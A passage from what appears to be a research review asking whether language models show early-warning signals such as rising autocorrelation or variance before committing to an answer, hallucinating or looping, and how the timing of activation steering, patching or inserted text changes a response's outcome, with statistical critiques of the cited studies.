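The idea of a basin applies more literally to latent reasoning models, which solve a problem by repeatedly updating a hidden state instead of writing out steps. These models do have a resting state, because further updates leave the solution unchanged. In *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning*, Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026) ran such models on Sudoku grids, mazes and other puzzles from many slightly different starting states. On hard puzzles, the starting states that led to fast and slow solutions formed a fractal pattern, with fine structure at every scale. Two almost identical starts could reach the same solution after very different numbers of updates.

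The delays occurred near saddles, which attract the state from some directions and repel it in others, like a mountain pass. The saddles corresponded to nearly correct answers, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit. The state moves slowly near a saddle because the way out is only slightly downhill. This is not critical slowing down, because a saddle is not a stable state.

Lai and colleagues found a bifurcation during training. They trained a small model to solve eight equations in eight unknowns, with each unknown equal to 0, 1 or 2. At first, the model settled into stable wrong answers. After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong answers became saddles and the model began to reach the right one. The slowly changing condition was the model's weights, which are fixed after training. Early warning signals might therefore appear across training checkpoints before a new ability emerges,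 but this bifurcation gives no reason to expect them within a single text-generation run.

*Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) treats layers as the time steps. It defines a basin by whether activations move closer to a reference state from one layer to the next while the model processes a token. Each layer has its own weights, and the sequence of layers ends when the model has produced its scores for the next token. Strong convergence across layers does not imply any convergence from one generated token to the next, which is what we would have to measure to give a warning during reasoning.

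### Text brings its own autocorrelation

Activations are the most promising place to look for slowing down, because they change at every token and are easy to record. But neighbouring activations resemble each other anyway, because the text stays on the same subject. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured this similarity by averaging the dot product between standardised activations at two positions a given distance apart. In Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, the similarity decreased more slowly with distance in deeper layers.

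To find out why, the researchers trained a small model on artificial sentences of 32 tokens. Each sentence grew from a single symbol, which fixed rules replaced with two symbols, then four, and so on, so the researchers knew which hidden symbols governed each stretch of text. The persistence of those symbols in the activations accounted for 55% to 95% of the autocorrelation. In pretrained language models, removing features that stayed active over long stretches significantly reduced the autocorrelation, while removing a feature that did not persist had no such effect.

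A rise in autocorrelation before commitment could mean only that the model has stopped comparing methods and begun a long calculation with one of them. Detrending would not remove this effect if the remaining fluctuations also became more alike from one step to the next. It would be better to compare traces where the model is about to commit with traces where it is not, on the same problem and at the same stage. Researchers could also run the same text through an unrelated model. If that model's activations show the same rise, the text alone is enough to explain it.

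The surrogate series also have to match the long memory of text. Under the power law that Nakaishi and colleagues found near temperature 1, the correlation at a distance of 100 words is 40% of its value at a distance of one word. In a series with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.90 and no longer memory, it would be 0.003%. Long memory produces long drifts by chance, so surrogates without it would make many of those drifts look like significant warnings.

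## Have the warning signals been observed in language models?

The warning signals have not been convincingly observed in language models. A few studies have looked for rising variance or persistence before a model's output shifts, but they are either too small or too poorly documented to settle the question. There appears to be no good published test of whether autocorrelation rises, or recovery from small disturbances slows, before a model commits to an answer. Several related signals predict wrong answers better than chance, but most measure how uncertain the model is rather than how slowly it recovers from disturbances.

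### The few direct tests

The most direct test so far is a small exploratory experiment in which a student ran 26 long conversations with Llama-3.1-70B. In 14 of them the model had a standing instruction never to use contractions, and in the other 12 adversarial prompts pushed it to break its safety instructions. The model eventually broke its instructions in 21 conversations. In 20 of those the break was sharp, most often around turn 10. The student recorded activations at turns 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, and found no spike in variance before the breaks.

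Six snapshots could hardly have shown a warning signal. If the break comes at turn 10, only the snapshot at turn 5 precedes it, and one measurement is not enough to compute a variance over time. Long dialogues are still a promising place to look, because the opening instruction gets a little farther back with every turn, which is at least somewhat like a slowly changing outside condition.

The activations at turn 5 also predicted whether a dialogue would eventually break, with 71.4% accuracy. That figure probably means 10 correct predictions out of the 14 contraction dialogues, since all 12 safety dialogues broke and so had no variation to predict. But nine of the 14 contraction dialogues broke, so always guessing "break" would have been right nine times.

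Miranda Júnior reports the opposite result, with variance and entropy rising and the gap between the model's top scores narrowing, typically 3 to 8 tokens before the hallucinated output. This is part of a theory that treats hallucinations as transitions between stable and unstable regimes. The published summary presents the result as critical slowing down, but it doesn't name a model or dataset, or give the number of trials, a false-alarm rate or a comparison with ordinary text.

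The short lead also gives reason for doubt. A change that starts eight tokens before the event fills at most eight places in a window of 50, so it would barely change a rolling statistic. A much shorter window would be too noisy, since with eight points an autocorrelation of 0.37 has a standard error of about 0.33. Two of the three reported changes, higher entropy and a narrower gap, are simply signs of uncertainty.

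In *Temporal Instability Phases Precede Reasoning Failure in Generative Models*, Pendyala (2026) looked instead at how long unstable states last. The study scored successive responses on five qualities, including factual grounding and readiness to revise. Unstable states lasted longer than in shuffled copies of the same data, and the chance of failing soon was up to 58% higher during them. A later version, *Temporal Instability Phases Precede and Predict Reasoning Error in Generative Pre-Trained Transformers*, reports that higher-risk states were followed by more failures in each of four held-out sets of GPT conversations.

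Shuffling is a sound way to check whether risk persists, but persistent risk has simpler explanations than slowing down. A conversation that turns to a difficult subject usually stays on it for several turns, so failures would cluster even without slowing down. The theory more specifically predicts that persistence increases as the failure gets closer.

Jaca and colleagues came closest to measuring a recovery rate, in their experiments with slightly altered prompts. In roughly 90% of pairs, the two runs at first produced the same tokens, and the distance between their activations could shrink before a token differed. This shrinking is a form of recovery, and researchers could compare its speed near the point where the model commits to an answer and far from it. Jaca and colleagues were studying chaos and did not relate the shrinking to when the model settled on an answer.

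*EigenTrack* (2025) uses a measure similar to rolling variance. It measures how much the activations in a sliding window vary along their main directions, and feeds these and other statistics to a classifier trained to detect hallucinations. The classifier can use any pattern in its inputs, including a fall in variance, so its success would not show that variance rises before a hallucination.

*Emergent Slow Thinking in LLMs as Inverse Tree Freezing* (2025) reports a clear variance peak, but during training. The length of a model's solutions to a problem varied most when its accuracy on that problem jumped, so the peak gave no warning of the jump. A temporary mixture of two kinds of solution with different lengths could also produce such a peak, just as variance rises in a lake that flickers between two states.

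*Entropy Collapse* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that a broad class of systems loses diversity through a first-order transition, meaning a discontinuous jump, and that such transitions show no critical slowing down, so there would be no warning signal to find. This claim is too broad, because a fold bifurcation also produces a discontinuous jump, yet recovery from disturbances slows beforehand unless noise tips the system early.

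### An instability measure built from token probabilities

The best-documented related signal needs only the model's token probabilities. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, define instability at token t as

Iₜ = Dₜ + Hₜ

where Hₜ is the next-token entropy and Dₜ measures how far the next-token distribution has moved since the previous token. If p and q are the two distributions and m is their average, then

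D = ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m)

This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero if the distributions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, if they have no tokens in common. The score for a whole trace is its highest value of I.

On 300 grade-school mathematics problems, this score predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74 across two small models and several temperatures. In larger runs with six models, the AUROC was 0.64 to 0.71 on the full set of those problems and 0.57 to 0.68 on multi-step trivia. The relationship reversed on a logic test, although the model tested answered only about 8 of 300 questions correctly.

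Almost all of this comes from entropy. For one of the small models, the full score reached 0.657, the highest entropy alone reached 0.650, and the highest D alone reached 0.511, which is close to guessing. The lamp problem shows a likely reason. After "20%", the model gives most of the probability to "of", and after "of", it gives most to "60". The two distributions barely overlap, so D is near its maximum of about 0.69 even though nothing unusual has happened. If this happens at most tokens, only H can distinguish one trace from another. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

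Shuffling the distributions within each trace lowered the AUROC only from 0.657 to 0.652. The measure therefore hardly depends on the order of events, although a measure of how reasoning develops over time should.

The timing of the peak may be more informative. In a separate set of 100 traces, Chen and colleagues compared accuracy by where the peak occurred.

| Position of the peak | Traces | Correct answers |
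|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the trace | 57 | 46% |
| Second quarter | 29 | 35% |
| Second half | 14 | 14% |

They interpret early instability as a disturbance from which the model can still recover, and late instability as one that leaves too little time. The last row represents two correct answers out of 14, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The same ordering appeared when they looked for the peak only within the first 50 tokens, which makes it less likely that late peaks are bad just because the text is about to end. But harder problems may also have their difficult step later. A more basic problem for live monitoring is that it's impossible to tell whether the current peak is the highest until the trace is finished.

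### Why rising uncertainty is not slowing down

A model can become less certain of its next token without recovering any more slowly from disturbances.

Suppose that 10% of tokens are real choices with an entropy of 1, the rest have an entropy of 0, and the choices are scattered at random. The mean entropy is 0.10 and the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the share of choices doubles to 20%, the mean rises to 0.20 and the variance to 0.16. A larger share of choices can therefore make entropy and variance rise together, as Miranda Júnior reports, without changing the lag-1 autocorrelation, which stays at zero.

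Real traces have a similar mix of tokens, so anything that makes uncertain tokens more common will usually raise the variance. Rising variance is therefore a poor signal of slowing down here unless autocorrelation also rises, and text can raise autocorrelation by itself.

Uncertainty also tends to fall, not rise, as a model settles on an answer. *ERR+* (2026) averaged the entropy of many mathematical reasoning traces and found that it fell after an exploratory phase and stayed low in correct traces, but stayed high in wrong ones. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) cites several studies with similar findings. This pattern can help predict whether an answer will be right, but it is much less useful for warning that the model is about to commit to one. High entropy shows only that the model has many options, and the fall may come after it has chosen.

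### Drift, repetition and reasoning that never ends

Long outputs can degrade gradually, which makes them look more like a lake under growing pressure. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, combine three symptoms in an index:

fatigue = 0.40 × lost attention to the prompt + 0.35 × abnormal entropy + 0.25 × drift

Each symptom is scored from 0 to 1. Drift is the distance between the current activations and those at the last token of the prompt, and entropy counts as abnormal if it is too high or too low. Across nine models, the index predicted worse task performance with an AUROC of 0.95, and its correlation with repetition was 0.94.

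These figures are high, but the index could achieve them by detecting repetition that has already begun, since a model repeating a sentence is nearly certain of each next word and therefore has low entropy. The index also tracks how far the model has drifted, and a steadily growing distance doesn't show whether recovery is slowing.

De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, separate warning from detection much more carefully. They studied responses that fall into a repetitive loop and stay there until they reach the length limit. A loop is one of the few real resting states in text generation, so it should be a favourable case for the theory. They sampled 36,300 responses from each of three models, checked by hand where each loop in the test set began, and set every detector's threshold so that about 5% of healthy responses would trigger an alarm. They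 then measured how often the first alarm came before the loop.

| Detector | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms at random tokens | 25% | 34% | 17% |
| Share of recent text that repeats earlier text | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Entropy over a recent window | 11% | 12% | 8% |
| Probe on the activations | 66% | 59% | 26% |

The percentages refer to loops that set off an alarm at some point. Repetition over a window is a crude measure of autocorrelation in text, and it gave warning hardly more often than random alarms did. Low entropy gave warning even less often, because entropy usually fell only after the loop had begun. De Negri and colleagues did not test the classical statistics on activations, so slowing down could still occur there.

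The activations often change before a loop in a way that the probes can detect. On the first two models, the median first alarm came 172 and 137 tokens before the loop. But on prompts from sources absent from the probes' training data, the share of early alarms fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral.

Response length may partly explain even the good results. On Apertus and Llama, loops usually began after a healthy response would have ended, so a probe could improve its score by recognising long responses. One rule in the study, which raised an alarm only when a response hit the length limit, had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, although its alarms came far too late to serve as warnings. *How Hard Does It Think?* (2026) similarly found that counting the tokens in a finished trace detected reasoning errors about as well as measuring how its activations changed.

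Some reasoning fails by going on indefinitely. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 200 AIME problems. In 38% of the runs, the model was still reasoning at 10,000 tokens, and it got 7% of those right, compared with 90% of the rest. The researchers tried to predict from the first 50 to 300 tokens which runs would finish.

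Their simpler classifier comes close to testing the classical signals, because its inputs included the standard deviation of entropy and its trend over time. It scored between 0.53 and 0.60, while a probe on the activations scored between 0.56 and 0.62. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063).

Even these scores may be too high, because Oladri and colleagues replaced any AUROC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so a useless classifier would also score above 0.5 on average. With 200 problems, it would average about 0.53 if they did this once for the whole set, and about 0.58 if they did it separately for each of the five parts of the data. The variance and trend of entropy therefore gave little or no warning, at least this early in the reasoning.

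### Flickering between answers

In generated text, flickering would mean that the model's preferred answer switches back and forth before it settles. This switching also occurred on Zhang and colleagues' even-or-odd questions, all of which the model got right, so it doesn't always mean that the outcome is in doubt.

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, looked for switching by sampling five short completions after each reasoning step and measuring how much their answers disagreed. The final answer was more often right when disagreement never rose from one step to the next than when it rose at least once, as it might if the model switched answers.

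*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) repeated the test on four models with a preregistered analysis. For the model that Zhao used, steady traces were right more often than other traces, by 9.6 percentage points on grade-school problems and 27.5 points on competition problems. However, in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, disagreement at the last step alone predicted errors better than the presence of a rise did. That comparison somewhat favours the last step, because Cochran used the same five completions to measure disagreement there and to decide whether the answer was right.

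Small samples can also make a model's answer probabilities appear to shift when they haven't. Suppose the true probabilities of two answers stay at 0.7 and 0.3 while five completions are sampled at each of five measurements. The split between answers will vary by chance, and measured disagreement will rise at least once in 89% of traces. If the probabilities stay at 0.98 and 0.02, this happens in only 33%. Rises would therefore be more common in uncertain traces even if the true probabilities never changed, which may be why a plain measure of uncertainty did better.

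Only about 1% of a reasoning model's traces were steady, and the rest appeared to flicker. Some of this flickering may be the model really checking its work. But each completion stopped after 150 tokens, and if it had not stated an answer by then, the method could take the last number in it as the answer. A model that reasons at length would often seem to switch answers simply because it had not finished.

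Backtracking in the text is easier to see but no easier to interpret. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that words such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems" were common among the most uncertain 5% of tokens in a trace. These words may mark a point where the model could go either way, or the start of a useful check.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes three responses to a planted error. In its example, someone changes "5 + 3 = 8" to "5 + 7 = 12" in a problem about apples. The model may carry on with 8 despite the change, write "Wait" and correct the error, or continue with 12. Only the correction looks like flickering, and an overseer would want to keep that response.

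*Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (Ding, Fan and colleagues, 2026) used probes to estimate when a model was settling on an answer and when it was checking one. In Qwen and Llama models, failed traces had less checking relative to commitment, although the timing differed between models. An alarm that treated every switch as a danger sign could therefore interrupt some of the most useful reasoning.

Huo and Johnson show that competing content can make a simplified model alternate between two kinds of output in a regular cycle, even with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. Alternation in a model's text can therefore be deterministic, and a lasting shift need not follow.

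Nobody seems to have shown that models switch answers more often shortly before they commit to one. Researchers could test this by asking for an immediate answer after every sentence and counting the switches, with enough samples each time to rule out chance. Resampling the rest of the reasoning from before and after each switch would show whether the switch changed the likely outcome.

### A test that would decide

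Existing methods are enough for a much better test. It would need to distinguish slowing down from the effects of uncertainty, length and changes of subject, and it could work as follows.

1. **Match the runs.** Researchers sample many runs of each problem and date commitment by resampling. If one run commits at token 900, its partner is another run on the same problem that is still open at token 900 and stays open for at least 200 more tokens. The comparison covers tokens 700 to 900 in both, so neither the problem nor the position can explain a difference.

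2. **Choose the statistics in advance.** These would be the lag-1 autocorrelation and variance of a named quantity, such as the log-odds between two answers or the activations along one direction. Window length and detrending also have to be fixed beforehand.

3. **Account for the text.** The test should include both checks on the autocorrelation of text itself, which are surrogate series with long memory and an unrelated model reading the same traces.

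4. **Measure recovery directly.** At a chosen token, researchers add a small random vector to the activations of one copy of a run and leave another copy alone. They make both copies continue with the same text, because a single different token would separate them at once. Suppose the difference between the copies falls to 37% of its original size after 10 tokens when commitment is far away, and after 40 tokens when it is close. Recovery has then slowed fourfold.

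5. **Run the alarm forward.** The matched pairs are chosen by how they ended, so they can't show how well an alarm would work in practice. For that, researchers fix a threshold on one set of problems and apply it to every run on another, including runs that never commit. As in De Negri and colleagues' study, they set a limit on false alarms and compare the result with random alarms and a rule based on length.

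6. **Beat plain entropy.** The classical signals have to improve on a detector that already knows the current entropy, the position in the trace and the probability of the leading answer.

The fourth step also needs a version in which the model writes freely after the disturbance, as it would in use. Two existing experiments offer a template. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had another model introduce a mistake such as changing 1.5 to 15, and measured how often the first model still reached the right answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) made seven kinds of change at fixed points in a model's own reasoning. Neither experiment placed its changes according to their distance from commitment, which is the comparison needed here.

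The matched comparison would not need a very large sample. A rise in autocorrelation from 0.37 to 0.50 is too small to detect in a single window of 50 points, but averaged over 17 matched pairs, the difference would be about three times its standard error. Real traces vary more than this calculation allows and would need more pairs. An alarm has to work on one trace at a time, which is harder. Slowing down could therefore be real on average but still useless for deciding when to intervene.

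## How does the effect of an intervention depend on when it is made?

Interventions made earlier in a response usually change its outcome more. This fits the idea that a small intervention can change the outcome near a tipping point, but there are other possible explanations. An early intervention often lasts longer, leaves more text in which its effect can show, and comes before the model has written anything that points the other way. Most experiments on timing change several of these factors at once.

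### Steering one response from every token

The idea that steering works best before commitment comes largely from Zur and colleagues, who combined Forking Paths Analysis with activation steering in Llama-3.2 3B. They chose four questions on which the model was unsure, meaning its most common answer appeared in four to six of ten samples. In their main example, a book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model has to find the profit or loss at a price of 25.75. The cost is 25.00, so the right answer is a 3% profit. The model found the cost, wrote that it could now "calculate the loss", and answered that the sale made a 3% loss.

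The experiment had three steps.

1. The steering vector was the difference in average activations between 500 responses that ended in the target answer and 500 that did not. The researchers took it from the token and layer where it best separated the two groups, which in this example was token 200, near the end of the response.
2. At each token of the original response, they kept the text up to that point and sampled ten continuations, adding the vector at that token and at every later one.
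3. They measured success as the share of continuations that reached the target answer, minus the probability of reaching it without steering.

Steering toward the right answer worked fairly well until token 114, the word "loss", where the outcome distribution also swung to the wrong answer. After that, success was close to zero. Across the tokens of this response, the correlation between steering success and the unsteered probability of the right answer, both on a logarithmic scale, was 0.57. The average correlation over the four examples was 0.64.

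Late steering failed even though it continued through the tokens that stated the answer. If the vector had worked only by making the correct option's letter more likely at the end, it would have worked from any starting point.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Neighbouring tokens share almost all of their preceding text, so the points are far from independent, and the four responses are closer to four observations than to several hundred. Much of the correlation could also come from a single event, since both quantities are high before "loss" and low after it.

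The measure of success could also explain part of the drop, because a probability close to zero takes much stronger steering to change visibly. If steering always quadrupled the odds of the right answer in the lamp problem, it would raise the probability from 50% to 80%, but from 1% to only about 4%.

| Text so far | Probability of 75 | After quadrupling the odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… so we" | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.29 |
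| "… so we add" | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| "… so we add 20% of 60, which is 12, and get 72." | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The push is equally strong in every row, but the gain in probability falls by about four-fifths. Comparing odds instead of probabilities would avoid this problem, but it takes many more samples. Researchers would need about 100 completions with steering and 100 without to tell a probability of 0.02 from one of 0.08 with any confidence.

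Zur and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the outcome distribution from Llama's activations, using ten algebra questions. They trained a second probe on Gemma-2 2B's activations for the same text. The average error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, was 0.11 for Llama's activations and 0.19 for Gemma's, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer. Most of the predictable information was therefore in the text, though Llama's activations seem to have added something. The gap between the two probes may also exist because Gemma is smaller and extracts less information from the text. The researchers tested both probes on held-out tokens rather than new questions, which probably lowered both errors.

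### An earlier start is also a larger dose

Zur and colleagues steered from the chosen token to the end of the response. In a response of about 200 tokens, starting at token 20 means steering about 180 tokens, while starting at token 110 means steering about 90. Starting later reduces both the amount of steering and the text left to influence, so success could decline gradually even if the model never committed to an outcome.

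Neither of these can explain the abrupt drop at token 114, because starting one token later lowers the dose by only about 1%. Something about the word "loss", or about the model's state after writing it, must have mattered, but we can't determine which from this experiment.

Raising the strength of late steering until the doses match is not a reliable remedy. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports using strengths of up to 50 in a Gemma model when steering either the last prompt token alone or every generated token, but only up to 5 when steering every prompt token. The same total dose can therefore be harmless at some token positions and disruptive at others.

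The effect can also depend on whether an intervention is concentrated or spread across several exposures. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, steered models toward positive or negative feeling while they wrote about one of two made-up zones, then switched the steering off and asked the models which zone they would continue in. For the same total strength, one concentrated exposure tended to shift the choice more than several weaker ones.

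A better comparison uses brief interventions of the same strength and length at different positions. These interventions can be very short. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the model's stored activations for the prompt only once, before the model starts to write.

### Correcting and corrupting a first word

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (Akarlar, 2026) used short pulses to study commitment at the start of a response. Akarlar sampled 20 completions from the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B for each of 61 prompts, which included unfinished sentences such as "The capital of Myanmar is a city called". On 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct and two false completions. In 23 of the 25 prompts that Akarlar analysed further, the correct and false runs had clearly different next-token probabilities after one generated token.

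Such an early split is unsurprising when the first word is the answer. One run begins with "Naypyidaw", the capital, and another with "Yangon", the largest city. After that, the two runs contain different text, so the model's predictions would differ whether or not either run had entered a basin. Akarlar acknowledges that the method measures the consequences of the split, not its mechanism.

Akarlar tested how easily a run could change course using activation patching, which here meant replacing the run's activations at one layer and one token with those from a run that had gone the other way. Each patching condition in the main experiment had 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts.

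| Intervention | Target outcome | Share of trials | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct activations into a false run, best layer | Correct | 8 of 24 (33.3%) | 18–53% |
| False activations into a correct run, best layer | False | 21 of 24 (87.5%) | 69–96% |
| Correct activations from a different prompt into a false run | Correct | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 6–25% |
| New sample without patching | Correct | 5 of 48 (10.4%) | 5–22% |

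Akarlar concludes that false answers form a basin that is easy to enter and hard to leave, but the last row suggests a simpler explanation. Without patching, these prompts gave a correct completion only about one time in ten. If the model already tends to give the false completion, almost any disturbance will turn correct runs false more often than it turns false runs correct. The controls all test correction, so they don't measure how often a correct run would turn false after receiving activations from, for example, another correct run.

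The correction rate of 33.3% is also the highest of 28 layers, which averaged 16.0%. If every layer had a true rate of 16% and the layers' results were independent, the best layer would reach 33% by chance in about half of experiments like this. The average corruption rate was 68.5%, so the asymmetry between corruption and correction does not depend on choosing the best layer, though its cause remains unclear.

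Akarlar then varied the timing and length of the patch at layer 20. Correction succeeded in 29.2% of trials at step 1, just after the first generated token, but the rate fell to 12.5% by step 3. Patching one step corrected 12.5% of runs, and patching four consecutive steps corrected 33.3%. Corruption succeeded in 58% to 67% of trials at every step.

These differences are no larger than the variation between repeats of the same condition. A single patch at layer 20 and step 1 corrected 3 of 24 runs in one part of the study, 5 in another and 7 in a third. The supposed effect of timing is a drop of the same size, from 7 corrected runs to 3. The longer patch was also a larger dose, so its greater success would not show that escaping a basin requires persistence.

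The results provide little evidence about long reasoning. By step 3, the model may have finished naming the wrong city, whereas a reasoning model can write hundreds of tokens and correct itself before it reaches an answer. None of the four prompts that needed several steps of inference produced both correct and false completions.

### Moving a single pulse

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied the same brief intervention at different times. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer grade-school problems directly, without explanations. To choose what to steer, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for the features that differed most between prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and prompts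 that did not.

Strengthening one such feature at the first generated token raised accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3%, as the model began to write out its working despite the instruction. An ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning gave 79.3%. The pulse had much less effect when applied just after the first token, and its effect quickly approached zero at later tokens. When the pulse strengthened ten features together, its effect declined more gradually.

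The dose was the same at each position, so it can't explain either decline. He and colleagues offer two explanations. An early pulse gives the model more room for intermediate calculations, and by the time of a late pulse the model may already be close to an answer or committed to one. These explanations are hard to separate on their task because some unsteered answers were only about three tokens long. In one example, the most likely first tokens included "$", "16" and "12" without steering, but the most likely was "Let" with steering. A pulse at the first token can therefore determine whether the response begins with an answer or an explanation, while a slightly later pulse may come after the model has written the answer.

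The comparison also favoured the first token, because the researchers selected the features by their activity there. Any such bias in Zur and colleagues' experiment would have favoured late steering, since the vector in the main example came from near the end of the response, so the advantage they found for early steering is more convincing.

Some effects also take time to appear. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), which steers single neurons, found that a change in one behaviour took at least eight generated tokens to become visible, however strong the steering, while a change of language could appear at the next token. If an effect takes eight tokens to appear, a pulse five tokens before the end will seem to fail even if the model could still be steered. The delay can also span a whole chain of reasoning. Zhu and Zhu found that a brief pulse at the end of the prompt could still affect the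 format of the final answer.

### Pushing a model to stop or continue

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, studied timing in much longer reasoning. In three 32-billion-parameter models, they examined answer proposals, which are sentences where a model arrives at an answer and could plausibly stop. Between 84% and 89% of responses contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed it about five to nine times on average. Commitment here therefore mostly means deciding to stop rather than choosing between answers. The next word signalled backtracking, such as "Wait" or "But", after at least half of the earlier proposals, but after only about 2% or less of the final ones.

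At each proposal, the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They subtracted the average activations for low ratings from those for high ratings to get a confidence direction. Adding this direction at a single token lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 0.22 to 0.34, depending on the model, and subtracting it raised that probability by 0.36 to 0.42.

They then steered every token that followed a proposal. The table gives the average change in remaining length over the three models.

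| Start of steering | Push toward stopping | Push toward continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier proposal | 1,323 tokens shorter | 2,511 tokens longer |
| Final proposal | 107 tokens shorter | 370 tokens longer |

Steering toward stopping could have only a small effect after the final proposal, because little text was left to cut. Steering toward continuing is a better test. It added only 370 tokens when applied late, although the models had room for 32,768. This looks like real resistance to steering, but a response that ends quickly also receives less steering. The researchers could also identify a final proposal only in hindsight, once the model had stopped, so the final proposals probably include the cases in which the model was most ready to stop.

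At earlier proposals that the model was about to reconsider, steering one token reduced the immediate probability of backtracking much more than adding a confident sentence did. But in all three models, the added sentence made the model more likely to finish reasoning within the next 128 tokens. This may be because the sentence stays in the text that the model reads, while the direct effect of steering fades.

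Cheng and colleagues also tried weak steering toward stopping without knowing where the proposals would appear. Steering from the first token shortened responses by 8% to 20%, depending on the model, and lowered average accuracy by 0.4 to 2.3 percentage points. Steering from token 5,000 shortened them by 3% to 10% and changed accuracy by −0.7 to +0.4 points. The researchers suggest that early confidence prevents useful backtracking at important steps.

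A smaller dose of steering could explain this just as well. On grade-school problems, the responses steered from the start averaged only 1,100 to 1,500 tokens, so with a late start, few responses would have reached token 5,000 and received any steering. Starting later also did not always help. On AIME problems, Olmo 3's accuracy was 80.8% without steering, 75.8% with an early start and 79.2% with a late one. For a distilled DeepSeek model, the figures were 63.3%, 60.8% and 58.3%. With 30 problems and four responses to each, a difference of five points is only six responses.

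Some behaviours can still be changed well into a response. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B at paragraph breaks to reduce how often it rechecked its work. Steering from the first break cut response length by 49%, and starting after 256, 512 or 1,024 tokens cut it by 52%, 47% and 44%, respectively. Unsteered responses averaged almost 3,900 tokens, so even the longest delay left plenty of text to steer. Rechecking also recurs throughout a response, so each new paragraph is another chance to prevent it. By contrast, a model may settle a choice between two answers only once, and steering after that point would be too late to change it.

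### How much text does it take to redirect a model?

An intervention can also be inserted text, with the dose measured in tokens. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) repeatedly fed GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, its own output for 30 steps. Such loops often settle into a recognisable pattern. Kaplanski inserted text partway through, then grouped similar outputs into clusters to see which cluster each run ended in.

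After an insertion of about 40 tokens, half of the runs ended in a different cluster from an undisturbed run of the same prompt. Two undisturbed runs already differed 35% of the time, so the insertion added about 15 percentage points. The rate levelled off near 67%, so inserting ten times as many tokens only about doubled the effect beyond chance, to a maximum of about 32 points at 400 tokens.

Whether the change lasted depended on how much earlier text the model could still read. When the loop kept only the latest 12,000 characters, inserting 400 tokens pushed 36% of runs out of their original cluster, and they stayed out until the final step. The inserted text itself had usually been dropped by the end. With the full history, 400 tokens had the same lasting effect in about half of the runs, and 1,500 tokens did in 75% to 80%.

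In another set of loops, each output replaced all the earlier text. Kaplanski compared making the inserted text the new state of the loop with showing it to the model for one step without keeping it. The second method changed the final cluster in 12% to 32% of runs, 60 to 80 percentage points less than the first. Part of this gap follows by definition, since replacing the state with new text changes the state. The experiments varied the size of the intervention, not its timing, and their outcomes were clusters of similar text rather than right or wrong answers. Still, they suggest that a brief intervention can have a lasting effect because the text it leaves behind stays in the model's context.

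### Three reasons a late push might fail

A late push might fail because the model has entered a basin, so that it returns to the same answer, perhaps in different words.

An intervention might also fail because too little text remains. The model may need to redo a calculation or write several more sentences before a change in its state can change its answer. In that case, the model isn't resisting the change, and the same intervention would work if the model had more text left to write.

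The third possibility is that the written text anchors the model. Once the model has written "so we add", the natural continuation is to add something, and the word "add" stays in the context for every later token.

The basin and anchoring explanations overlap because, without steering, a model's text determines its activations. In practice, they differ in how much of the text keeps the model on its answer. If a single phrase anchors the model, changing that phrase should make other answers likely again, whereas a model in a basin should tend to return to the same answer despite the change.

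Vitenko provides good evidence that most of an intervention's later effect can come through the text. Language models store activations for earlier tokens in a cache, which later tokens draw on. Vitenko took 789 answers written under steering and ran the exact text of each through the model twice, once with steering and once without. Steering changed the probability of the token right after a steered paragraph break by a median factor of 793. For all other tokens, which steering could affect only through the cache, the median factor was 1.00, and 99.1% of the factors lay between 0.8 and 1.2. So steering changed the first word of a paragraph, and nearly all of its later effect came from the new text.

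Stored activations can matter more in other settings. Berg and Kaiser also had models reread the text they had written under steering, this time with the steering off. Any difference in the model's choice that the text didn't account for had to come from the stored activations. In five of seven models, both the text and the stored activations affected the later choice. These results may differ from Vitenko's because Berg and Kaiser steered throughout whole passages, whereas Vitenko steered only at paragraph breaks, which make up 3% to 5% of tokens.

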